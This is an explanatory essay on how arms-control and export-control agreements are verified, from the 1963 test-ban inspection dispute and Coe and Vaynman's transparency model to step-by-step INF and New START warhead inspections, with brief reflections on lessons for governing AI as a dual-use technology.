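# Verification in Arms-Control and Export-Control Agreements, and Its Lessons for AI

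## What does verification check, and what makes a regime preventive or regulatory?

In arms-control agreements, states agree to limit, ban or give up certain weapons. Supplier states make a related kind of agreement, called an export-control arrangement, to refuse or supervise sales of the goods and know-how that others could use to make those weapons. Parties to either kind of agreement need to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Verification is the process in which a party, or an organisation acting for all the parties, gathers evidence about a state's conduct and judges from it whether the state is complying.

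The search for ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons is nearly as old as the weapons themselves. In November 1945 Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States called for enforceable protection against the military use of atomic energy but made no specific proposal for checking it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles in the 1970s, they monitored each other's weapons from a distance. They first inspected each other's missile bases under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

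Like nuclear physics and chemistry, artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. People who want international limits on AI need to know how anyone would check them. With that in mind, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five existing arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological technology and exports.

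### Evidence, judgement and enforcement

Monitoring is the part of verification that gathers evidence, such as satellite photographs of a missile field, an inspector's count of drums, or camera footage from a storage hall. Somebody then compares the evidence with the text of the agreement and judges whether the parties are complying. Compliance means doing what the agreement requires. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do about non-compliance, from a private complaint to sanctions. Some writers use "verification" for the judgement alone, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* does. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the broader sense, which includes monitoring.

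Monitoring is worth keeping separate from judgement, as a dispute from the 1980s shows. Early in that decade, the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars of that type only on the periphery of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union replied that this one was for tracking objects in space, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. Both sides agreed that the radar existed, but they disagreed about its purpose and where the edge of a country lies. The dispute ended only when Moscow admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019) recount it in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* and conclude that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgement, and sometimes of politics.

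Agreements differ in who does each job. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side collects its own data and judges compliance for itself. The two sides raise complaints privately in a joint commission. No outside body settles them, so a party that remains dissatisfied can only withdraw or take measures of its own. Treaties with many members usually give the monitoring to a standing organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, sends inspectors and reports to its 35-state Board of Governors. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, but the Board can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Even when an international body has a mandate to verify, the states that joined the treaty keep ultimate responsibility for assessing compliance, according to *Verification in all its aspects* (2007),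 a report by a United Nations panel of officials.

No treaty offers certainty that the parties are complying. American negotiators aimed to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force undetected. Which violations are significant depends on the size of the arsenals. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding a tenth of an arsenal matters far less when each side has 4,000 warheads than when each has 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could matter strategically if everyone else had none.

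A check can also be useful without being thorough. A government considering cheating does not know which site inspectors will choose or what a satellite has already recorded, and UNIDIR argues that this doubt deters cheating even where the chance of detection is low. But it deters only governments that care about the consequences of getting caught, which is why the handbook stresses that verification cannot replace enforcement.

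### Where the evidence comes from

Most verification systems begin with declarations, in which each state reports what items it has, where those items are and what condition they are in. States update these declarations at fixed intervals or when something moves, and others can check them.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence tools. A state can use them without permission from the country it is observing, and several American-Soviet treaties forbade either side to interfere with them. What these tools can detect has sometimes determined what a treaty covers. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. They therefore banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which both could detect from afar, but not underground tests.

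An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place that the agreement covers. Visits can be scheduled or come at short notice. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party demands because it suspects a violation, and governments have rarely asked for one. Inspectors can leave behind sensors such as cameras, radiation detectors, and seals that show whether anybody has opened a container since the last visit. Other sensors work from farther away, such as the seismic stations that detect underground explosions.

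Export licensing also produces evidence. A government that requires a licence to export a sensitive machine learns who wants it and for what, and can demand a certificate from the buyer stating where and how it will be used. An end-use check is a later visit or inquiry to confirm that the buyer has kept those promises. People with no official role also supply evidence. The Landmine Monitor, a consortium of non-governmental organisations, publishes yearly reports on how states, including those that never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, treat it.

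### Two kinds of regime

A regime is an agreement together with the bodies and procedures that carry it out. Regimes differ in what they leave legal, which changes what inspectors look for.

A regulatory regime permits a capability within limits on number, type, place or use. Verifying compliance with it means counting or inspecting what the parties have declared. For example, under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads. Each declared its missiles and bombers to the other and admitted inspectors to confirm the figures.

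A preventive regime aims to stop anyone from building, acquiring or passing on a capability, so verifying it means looking for something that should not be there. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, bans every nuclear explosion, so monitors have no permitted number to check. The ban also makes it much harder to develop a new warhead. A worldwide network of stations checks for ground tremors, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive traces in the atmosphere. The treaty has never entered into force, although much of the network is running.

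This is a working distinction, and usage varies. In European writing, "preventive arms control" has a narrower meaning. A reading list from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Jürgen Altmann and three colleagues, who argued that limits on numbers had done nothing to stop weapons from getting better. They proposed restricting military research and development before a destabilising weapon emerges. Altmann's later article, *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, describes a method of analysing the technology scientifically, evaluating the results against a set of criteria, and then drawing up options for restricting it.

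Whether any government has done this depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Case for Preventive Arms Control* (2017) gives the international ban on blinding lasers as an example, but according to the consortium's list, there has been practically no preventive arms control to date. The wording of the laser ban probably explains the disagreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that it forbids the use of lasers designed to blind but sets no limit on a laser's power or other technical traits. The ban came early but did not restrict research. Under the broader definition, a regime can be preventive even if the weapon has existed for a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, when five states already had the bomb, and its purpose was to stop others from getting it.

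Lamberth and Scharre sort agreements into four groups: those that deny access to a technology, those that ban a weapon but leave the technology available, those that cap quantities, and those that govern use in war. Denying access is clearly preventive and capping quantities is clearly regulatory, but many regimes have a preventive purpose and do mostly regulatory work from day to day. The IAEA's safeguards, its system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, exist to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, yet most of the work is continuous accounting of material that states may lawfully own. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons outright, but nobody could track every chemical that might go into one. Its negotiators therefore sorted the chemicals of concern into three lists, each with a different level of checking, and the chemical industry kept operating.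 Export control is also both preventive and regulatory, since officials block some sales and license others.

### Counting what is declared and searching for what is not

The difference matters because the two tasks need different evidence. Suppose a state declares 100 missile sites and lies about five. Inspectors visit ten sites a year, chosen at random. They miss every false entry only if all five are among the 90 sites they did not visit, which has a probability of (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 0.58. Their chance of catching the lie is therefore about 42 per cent in the first year, and about 88 per cent over four years if they draw a new sample each time. A small team can do this, and the state cannot know in advance which sites the team will visit.

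Suppose the declaration is truthful as far as it goes, but the state keeps five more missiles at a site it never mentioned. The same ten visits a year will never find them. Someone has to search the country or have a lead on where to look, because clean inspections at declared sites prove nothing about the rest. Mayhew and colleagues call this the difference between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Verification between nuclear powers has mostly checked correctness. Non-proliferation verification has to check completeness as well, a lesson the IAEA took from the discovery in 1991 of a secret Iraqi weapons programme that its checks on declared material had not been designed to find.

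A ban makes it easier to judge whether an object is a violation, but it doesn't make the object easier to find. An inspector who sees one missile has proof of a violation under a ban, but not under a limit of 100 missiles. UNIDIR says that bans are easier to verify than limits, and this reasoning helped persuade the INF negotiators to go to zero. Their search problem was also easier than most, since missiles are large and have no civilian equivalent. With dual-use technology, permitted activity can hide forbidden activity. The United Nations panel warned in 2007 that efforts to violate the rules on dual-use items might escape detection, or might not be confirmable as illicit even if someone noticed them.

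Negotiators can sometimes make a limit on missiles easier to verify by requiring every permitted missile to carry a unique tag that nobody can copy. Inspectors then don't need to know the total, because any untagged missile is a violation, wherever they find it.

### Checks inside a state and checks between states

The nuclear-policy analysts Panda and McKeon (2026) divide nuclear verification differently in *Trust, but P(verify)*. The IAEA does intra-state verification, in which inspectors examine one country's civilian programme to determine that it really is civilian. Arms control uses inter-state verification, in which rivals agree on a protocol and each uses it to judge whether the other is complying with their shared restrictions. Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI move freely between these models, though most borrow the first when they discuss checks on the computing power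 that companies use to train and run AI systems.

The distinction between inter-state and international-agency verification tracks whose secrets are at risk, not whether a regime is preventive or regulatory. The INF Treaty, for example, was inter-state and a complete ban. When IAEA inspectors visit an enrichment plant, the owner mainly worries about exposing its commercial designs, according to Mayhew and colleagues. Officers of a rival power inspecting a missile base see what they would need to attack it, so they are allowed to look at only a few things.

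### Durability and compliance

One measure for comparing regimes is durability, which covers how long an agreement stays legally in force and, measured separately, how long its verification keeps working. These periods can end at different times. New START took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, but Russia had halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. For the treaty's last three years, both governments said they were keeping to its limits, but CENJOWS (2026), a New Delhi defence institute, notes that they had no functioning framework for verifying this.

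Compliance is the other measure, and it can give the opposite result from durability. Two neighbouring states might agree to keep no more than 200 missiles each. Thirty years later the treaty is still in force and inspectors still visit the declared bases every spring, so the treaty does very well on both measures of durability. Since the third year, however, one state has kept 60 extra missiles in an undeclared tunnel. If the same states had instead signed a five-year treaty, complied with it fully and let it lapse, the treaty would have done well on compliance and poorly on durability.

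Compliance is also much harder to measure. The dates a treaty begins and ends are public, but a violation becomes known only if somebody finds it, so a regime with weak monitoring tends to look better kept than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the treaty, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme.

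## Why do states accept inspections of some technologies and refuse them for others?

Governments that worry about other states' violations often refuse to admit inspectors themselves. In early 1963, during negotiations with the United States over a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory. The United States had wanted twenty in 1961 and lowered its demand to seven in February 1963. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed with Britain that August did not ban underground tests.

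### What seismology could not settle

A deeply buried nuclear test produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Seismologists could detect waves from all but small explosions, but they often could not identify the source. As Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), experts initially relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, while an earthquake makes it first drop at some of them. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement.

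Advisers also overestimated how many earthquakes would be mistaken for nuclear tests. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, the figure had proved to be about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a state could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, although a government panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

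In February 1963 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union. He thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them, according to a *Memorandum for the File* (1963) by the CIA director, John McCone. If 25 remained, one was a hidden test, and inspectors chose at random, the American figure of seven inspections would give a 28 per cent chance of reaching the test, and the Soviet figure of three would give a 12 per cent chance. With three hidden tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be about 65 and 33 per cent. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, but seismology could not determine which of these risks a government should accept. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) therefore treats both figures as political judgements.

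Each inspection would have been a large operation. The State Department's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, a telegram instructing American negotiators, allows a team of 20 to spend six weeks searching up to 500 square kilometres. The team could fly helicopters at low level and ask to drill, which might take another three to six months. The Soviet Union could send an equal number of observers and keep the team out of a sensitive defence building. In March an American delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's complaint that nobody could yet say "the number of what?" The two sides never settled the inspection procedures.

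Khrushchev objected to inspections mainly because of the risk of espionage. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. He also denied Khrushchev's claim that an American envoy had suggested two to four inspections. Moscow may have been hiding weakness as well as real secrets. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it feared that spies among the inspectors would find out how greatly it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons.

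In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. The negotiators then settled for a partial ban, which each side could monitor for itself, and wrote no verification provisions into the treaty.

### A floor and a ceiling on transparency

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for failures like this one. Rival states could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and share the savings, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. They ask why states don't do that.

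In their model, state A monitors state B, which might build new weapons. In each period, A either acts against B (by war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own) or offers B a settlement of their dispute. B then decides whether to invest in weapons. Without an agreement, B invests because new weapons would force A to offer more. A either accepts this or responds with force or arms. Under an agreement, B refrains and A offers better terms, which it withdraws if it catches B cheating.

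B can stay closed, leaving A to rely on its own satellites and spies, or open itself to inspectors and other cooperative monitoring. Coe and Vaynman call the first arrangement a closed deal and the second an open deal. Neither will last if B expects to gain more by cheating than it risks losing. If we ignore the model's discount on future payoffs, B will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

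Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, k is the cost of the attempt, and G is what B would gain from the new weapons. S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A always learns of a successful attempt, because B would reveal its new weapons to get better terms. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by B's chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

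Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The temptation is then 4, so B must face at least a 40 per cent chance of losing the reward, which requires τ to be at least one third. If B has better engineers and λ is 0.2, the temptation rises to 9 and τ must be at least 0.875. This minimum is the transparency requirement. If A's satellites can meet it, the two states can make a closed deal. Otherwise, a deal requires B to let inspectors in.

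Inspectors may learn more than whether B is arming, though. They might see where B's air defences are weak, and if they see enough, A will do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. B can also throw the inspectors out and arm openly, so the agreement has to be worth more to both states than these alternatives. This limits how much inspection the states can accept, a limit Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. Suppose A would attack once monitoring could detect half of B's attempts. If B needs τ to be at least one third, the states can still agree to inspections, because any level between a third and a half will do, but if B needs 0.875, no level satisfies both sides.

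If states would accept unlimited monitoring, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be with no agreement, and both would save the cost of arming. The gap between the monitoring needed to deter cheating and the most that states will accept depends on what inspectors have to look at. Inspectors could check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

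The 1963 treaty was a closed deal in this sense. For underground tests, Washington appeared to require at least seven inspections and Moscow to allow no more than three, but these numbers were also bargaining positions. Foster privately told McCone that he would accept six.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three cases. The first is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American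 officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their argument assumes the United States cared more about disarming Saddam than about removing him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships through the Washington Treaty of 1922 and the London Treaty of 1930, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Land and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscripts could quickly fill out an army and civilian aircraft could become bombers. Allied inspectors had checked German forces after the First World War, so the powers knew that inspection was possible. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had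 dwindled. Ministers feared that if France, an ally, found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, so the case doesn't quite fit a model of two rivals.

Throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union faced a trade-off between detecting violations and protecting their own secrets. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The US government later decided that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to American plants. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed narrower inspections that both sides considered safe enough.

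The arms races in these three cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer from this that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The figure shows that the trade-off arose in important rivalries, but not how much spending an agreement would have prevented.

### Distinguishability and integration

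Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the object looks like, how its makers develop it, how armies deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, the minimum level of monitoring that states need is higher.

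Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread into everything. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn about other drones, their power systems and the country's capacity to make more in wartime. High integration therefore reduces how much inspection states will accept.

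Vaynman and Volpe used case studies to grade 24 weapons and weapon platforms of the industrial era as high or low on each property. Some technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. They looked at agreements and failed negotiations to see whether states had struggled to detect cheating or to protect secrets. They left out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these are hard to distinguish, widely used and not limited by any agreement, so they would have counted in the theory's favour even though states had little reason to limit them.

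| Combination | Episodes | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970 | Limits checked by satellite, later also by inspection |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Intrusive inspections of civilian plants |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships | Limits checked by intelligence alone |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Space technology from 1970 | Repeated talks, no limits on anti-satellite weapons |

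Long-range missiles are an example of a technology that became easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The United States dropped its demand, and the two governments agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better spy satellites. Both changes happened in the same years, so we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered more.

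Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Nuclear technology also has few uses, so inspectors who visit a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections with the Americans in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets but did not mention wider military risks. Inspections became the main check under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

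Warships have many uses, but heavy guns and armour set them apart from merchant ships, so governments could rely on intelligence and keep inspectors out of their shipyards. Where governments needed inspections of other conventional weapons, they restricted the inspections. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology there, and expect AI to end up there too. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to damage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle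 on the list of banned weapons. Satellites already served so many military and commercial purposes that American officials thought inspections would reveal too much.

### Cases that fit badly

States did make one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. This is reasonable if the theory is about which checks states can accept, but then the prediction that agreements will fail is hard to disprove. Vaynman and Volpe also graded the outcomes themselves, measuring success by the obstacles negotiators faced as well as by whether anyone signed, which leaves more room for interpretation than counting treaties would.

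The Soviet Union's decisions about nuclear inspections depended as much on how far inspectors could search and which states they would inspect as on the technology. In 1963 it refused inspections of suspected underground tests, which would have let inspectors search wide areas of Soviet territory picked by a rival. Five years later it backed a treaty that relied on inspecting nuclear plants. The plants were at known sites, and the treaty required inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union was exempt.

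Defeated states have much less choice about accepting inspections. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors into German industry. About 7,000 factories fell under the Allies' rules, and many could make both civilian and military goods. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the gap in power may explain these inspections better than the technology does. Inspectors still struggled to tell military machinery from civilian machinery, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under cover of railway work.

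### Politics and timing

Many scholars of arms control saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to agreement, and the test ban gives them good evidence. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban in 1963 even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. Seismologists then solved much of the technical problem of telling earthquakes from explosions, by finding that an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong waves through the earth's interior. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that Washington wanted in 1963. States nevertheless carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades and did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. The American military chiefs had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that underground testing continued.

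Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have influence because of the trade-off. Hawks demand more intrusive monitoring than the other side can safely accept, so the agreement fails at home. This explanation fits 1963 better than the 1970s, when seismology had answered many of the hawks' objections but states still did not agree to a comprehensive test ban.

Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology affects whether states agree, all else being equal, and not that it determines the outcome. They suggest that domestic politics and the balance of power may matter most where technology creates few obstacles. Politics also helped cause the later talks on inspections for biological weapons to fail, in a field where technology created many obstacles. Vaynman and Volpe's study isolates the effect of technology and does not measure its strength relative to other causes.

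Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that states also become more likely to sign an agreement when a new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest makes a rival harder to predict. The change need not bring a reformer to power, as long as it makes other governments less sure of their earlier beliefs about the rival.

How closely states monitor an agreement depends on how much they trusted the rival beforehand. States that had trusted a rival to show restraint without a treaty begin to doubt it, so they hedge with a formal agreement and light checks such as self-reporting. States that had expected a rival to cheat now see some chance that it won't, so they risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government if its rival complies and −5 if the rival cheats, even with inspectors limiting the damage. A government that thinks cheating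 is 90 per cent likely expects to lose 3.5 by signing. If upheaval in the rival's capital lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, the government expects to gain 1, although it still thinks the rival will probably cheat.

Vaynman opens with the example of the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued with him over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty in December, and it included inspections.

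Politics also affected how dangerous those inspections seemed. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet political leaders had come to believe their generals were resisting inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders then saw inspections as likely to embarrass the army but not to weaken the country.

Vaynman supports the argument with statistics and with cases that include India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. But governments and leaders change often, and Vaynman counts only about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, so most of these changes must have happened without an agreement following.

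## How were limits on American and Russian missiles checked?

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, in an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that is usually called SALT I. It froze the number of launchers on each side for five years. A launcher is a silo or a submarine's missile tube. Satellites could count silos, which take a long time to dig and stay in place, but a missile can be stored out of sight in any large shed.

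No inspectors visited missile sites under SALT I. Each side relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it. But satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. SALT I set no limit on warheads, and during the 1970s both countries deployed more and more missiles that carried several.

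### Counting down to zero under the INF Treaty

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, each side gave the other a list of its intermediate-range missiles and the places where it kept them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*, the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,752 missiles and the United States 689. Inspectors made baseline visits to check the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and came back to confirm that each base had closed.

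For the first three years each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the host had nine hours to bring a team of up to ten people to the site, the team could stay for 24 hours, and both team chiefs signed the report. By June 1991 each side had used all 60 inspections, and the two countries had destroyed every missile they had declared.

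The harder problem was the SS-25, a missile that the treaty permitted. Its range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty's limits, but the Soviet plant at Votkinsk that made it had also assembled the banned SS-20. Soviet crews moved the SS-25 by road in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that some canisters might hold an SS-20.

The Americans stationed inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk to monitor what left it. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In return, the United States accepted Soviet inspectors at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, and the first 22 arrived in July 1988. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the American mission lasted 13 years, and START I later extended it.

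Inspectors measured neutrons at former SS-20 bases that had become SS-25 bases. Warheads give off neutrons, which pass through the wall of a missile's canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles produced different neutron patterns. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at two Soviet bases while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Inspectors used these measurements as the benchmark.

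On later visits the inspectors set up their detector outside each canister and compared the reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, they accepted the missile as legal. If the difference was larger, the host had to open the canister. Regardless of the readings, the inspectors could then choose one canister at random and look inside, which let them check the detector itself. The tolerance was wide, but presumably smaller than the difference in readings between one warhead and three.

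### From START I to New START

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, again covered long-range missiles and cut their numbers. It provided for 12 types of on-site inspection, as well as continuous monitoring at factories. The treaty counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, even if it actually carried fewer. Inspectors could look at the warheads on a missile, but only to confirm that it did not exceed that number.

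Even this modest check led to arguments about secrecy. Russia put a cover over the front of the SS-25 before inspectors looked at it. The cover was 229 centimetres long and up to 132 centimetres across, according to an understanding published by the US Department of Defense. Russia agreed to let inspectors take extra measurements of the cover and use seals, so they could confirm how the crew had fitted it to the missile.

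New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in service. The last limit restricted how quickly a country could expand its force by filling empty launchers. Inspectors now counted the real warheads on missiles, but each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, because neither side kept its bombers loaded. The official total was therefore lower than the number of weapons each side could have used.

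The two governments exchanged a full database of their weapons and updated it every six months. They also had to report most changes, such as a missile leaving its silo for repair, within five days. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a permanent code that the owner applied and reported to the other side. An inspector at a base could read a missile's code and check whether the database listed it there.

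The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were for working bases with missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, were mainly for places where missiles were not ready for launch, such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, and for confirming that a side had destroyed or converted its weapons.

START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and critics saw New START's lower limit as a retreat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* replies that one inspection under the new treaty covered what had taken two under the old one. A Type One team counted the warheads on a missile and checked the base's records on the same visit. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *New START* argues that only two of START I's main verification provisions survived relatively intact, one of them the reliance on national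 technical means.

The largest loss was at Votkinsk, where the resident inspectors left permanently. New START instead required each side to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. This depended on the host sending the notice, whereas inspectors at the gate could see every missile that passed. However, a missile that left in secret would have been missing from the database, so inspectors could have recognised it as undeclared if they found it.

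### One warhead inspection, step by step

The *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describe how Type One inspections worked, such as an American team's inspection of a Russian base with missiles in silos.

The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team would land at one of two agreed airports, but did not say which base the team would visit. Russian escorts met the team of at most ten inspectors, examined their equipment, and could impound anything they thought might serve another purpose. The inspectors brought tape measures, torches, seals and radiation detectors, but the Russians supplied the camera and took any photographs.

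Within four hours of landing, the leader of the American inspection team told Russia in writing which base the team would inspect. Russia then had an hour to put restrictions in place. No missile, and no vehicle or container large enough to hide one, could leave the base, and crews could not open closed silos or start any work on warheads. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were there, the Americans could choose a different base or go home without using up an inspection.

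Russia had 24 hours to get the team to the base. An escort there gave the team a written statement of how many warheads each missile carried. The team leader then picked the missile to inspect, so the Russians had to commit to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would open. The leader could also pick one silo that the Russians had declared empty.

At the silo, the inspectors used a satellite-navigation receiver to confirm that they were in the right place. Russia provided the receiver, but the inspectors had tested it at known points near the airport and sealed it in its case. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of arc of the declared position, or about 370 metres in latitude.

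The inspectors then watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened the silo door. The front section of the missile holds the warheads inside re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect them as they fall back through the atmosphere. The crew could remove the front section and drive it to a nearby building. The inspectors searched the building beforehand, followed the front section there, and guarded or sealed the exits while the crew worked out of sight.

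During this time the crew put a cover, hard or soft, over each re-entry vehicle. The inspectors examined the covers before they were fitted. The covers hid the surface and exact shape of the re-entry vehicles, but the rules did not allow them to make the vehicles hard to count. Each inspector could then look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. If the escort had declared three warheads and the inspectors counted four covered re-entry vehicles, they had found a discrepancy.

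Missiles can also carry decoys and ballast, which did not count towards the limit. If the Russians said that an object was not nuclear, they had to satisfy the inspectors, and they could use a neutron detector to do it. The escort first measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 metres away, and took the average, B. The object passed as non-nuclear if its own average reading was no higher than

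B + 4√B

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Random radiation counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, which here is 10, so a harmless object would almost never exceed the threshold by chance. The detector gave only a count, so it revealed very little about how any warhead worked.

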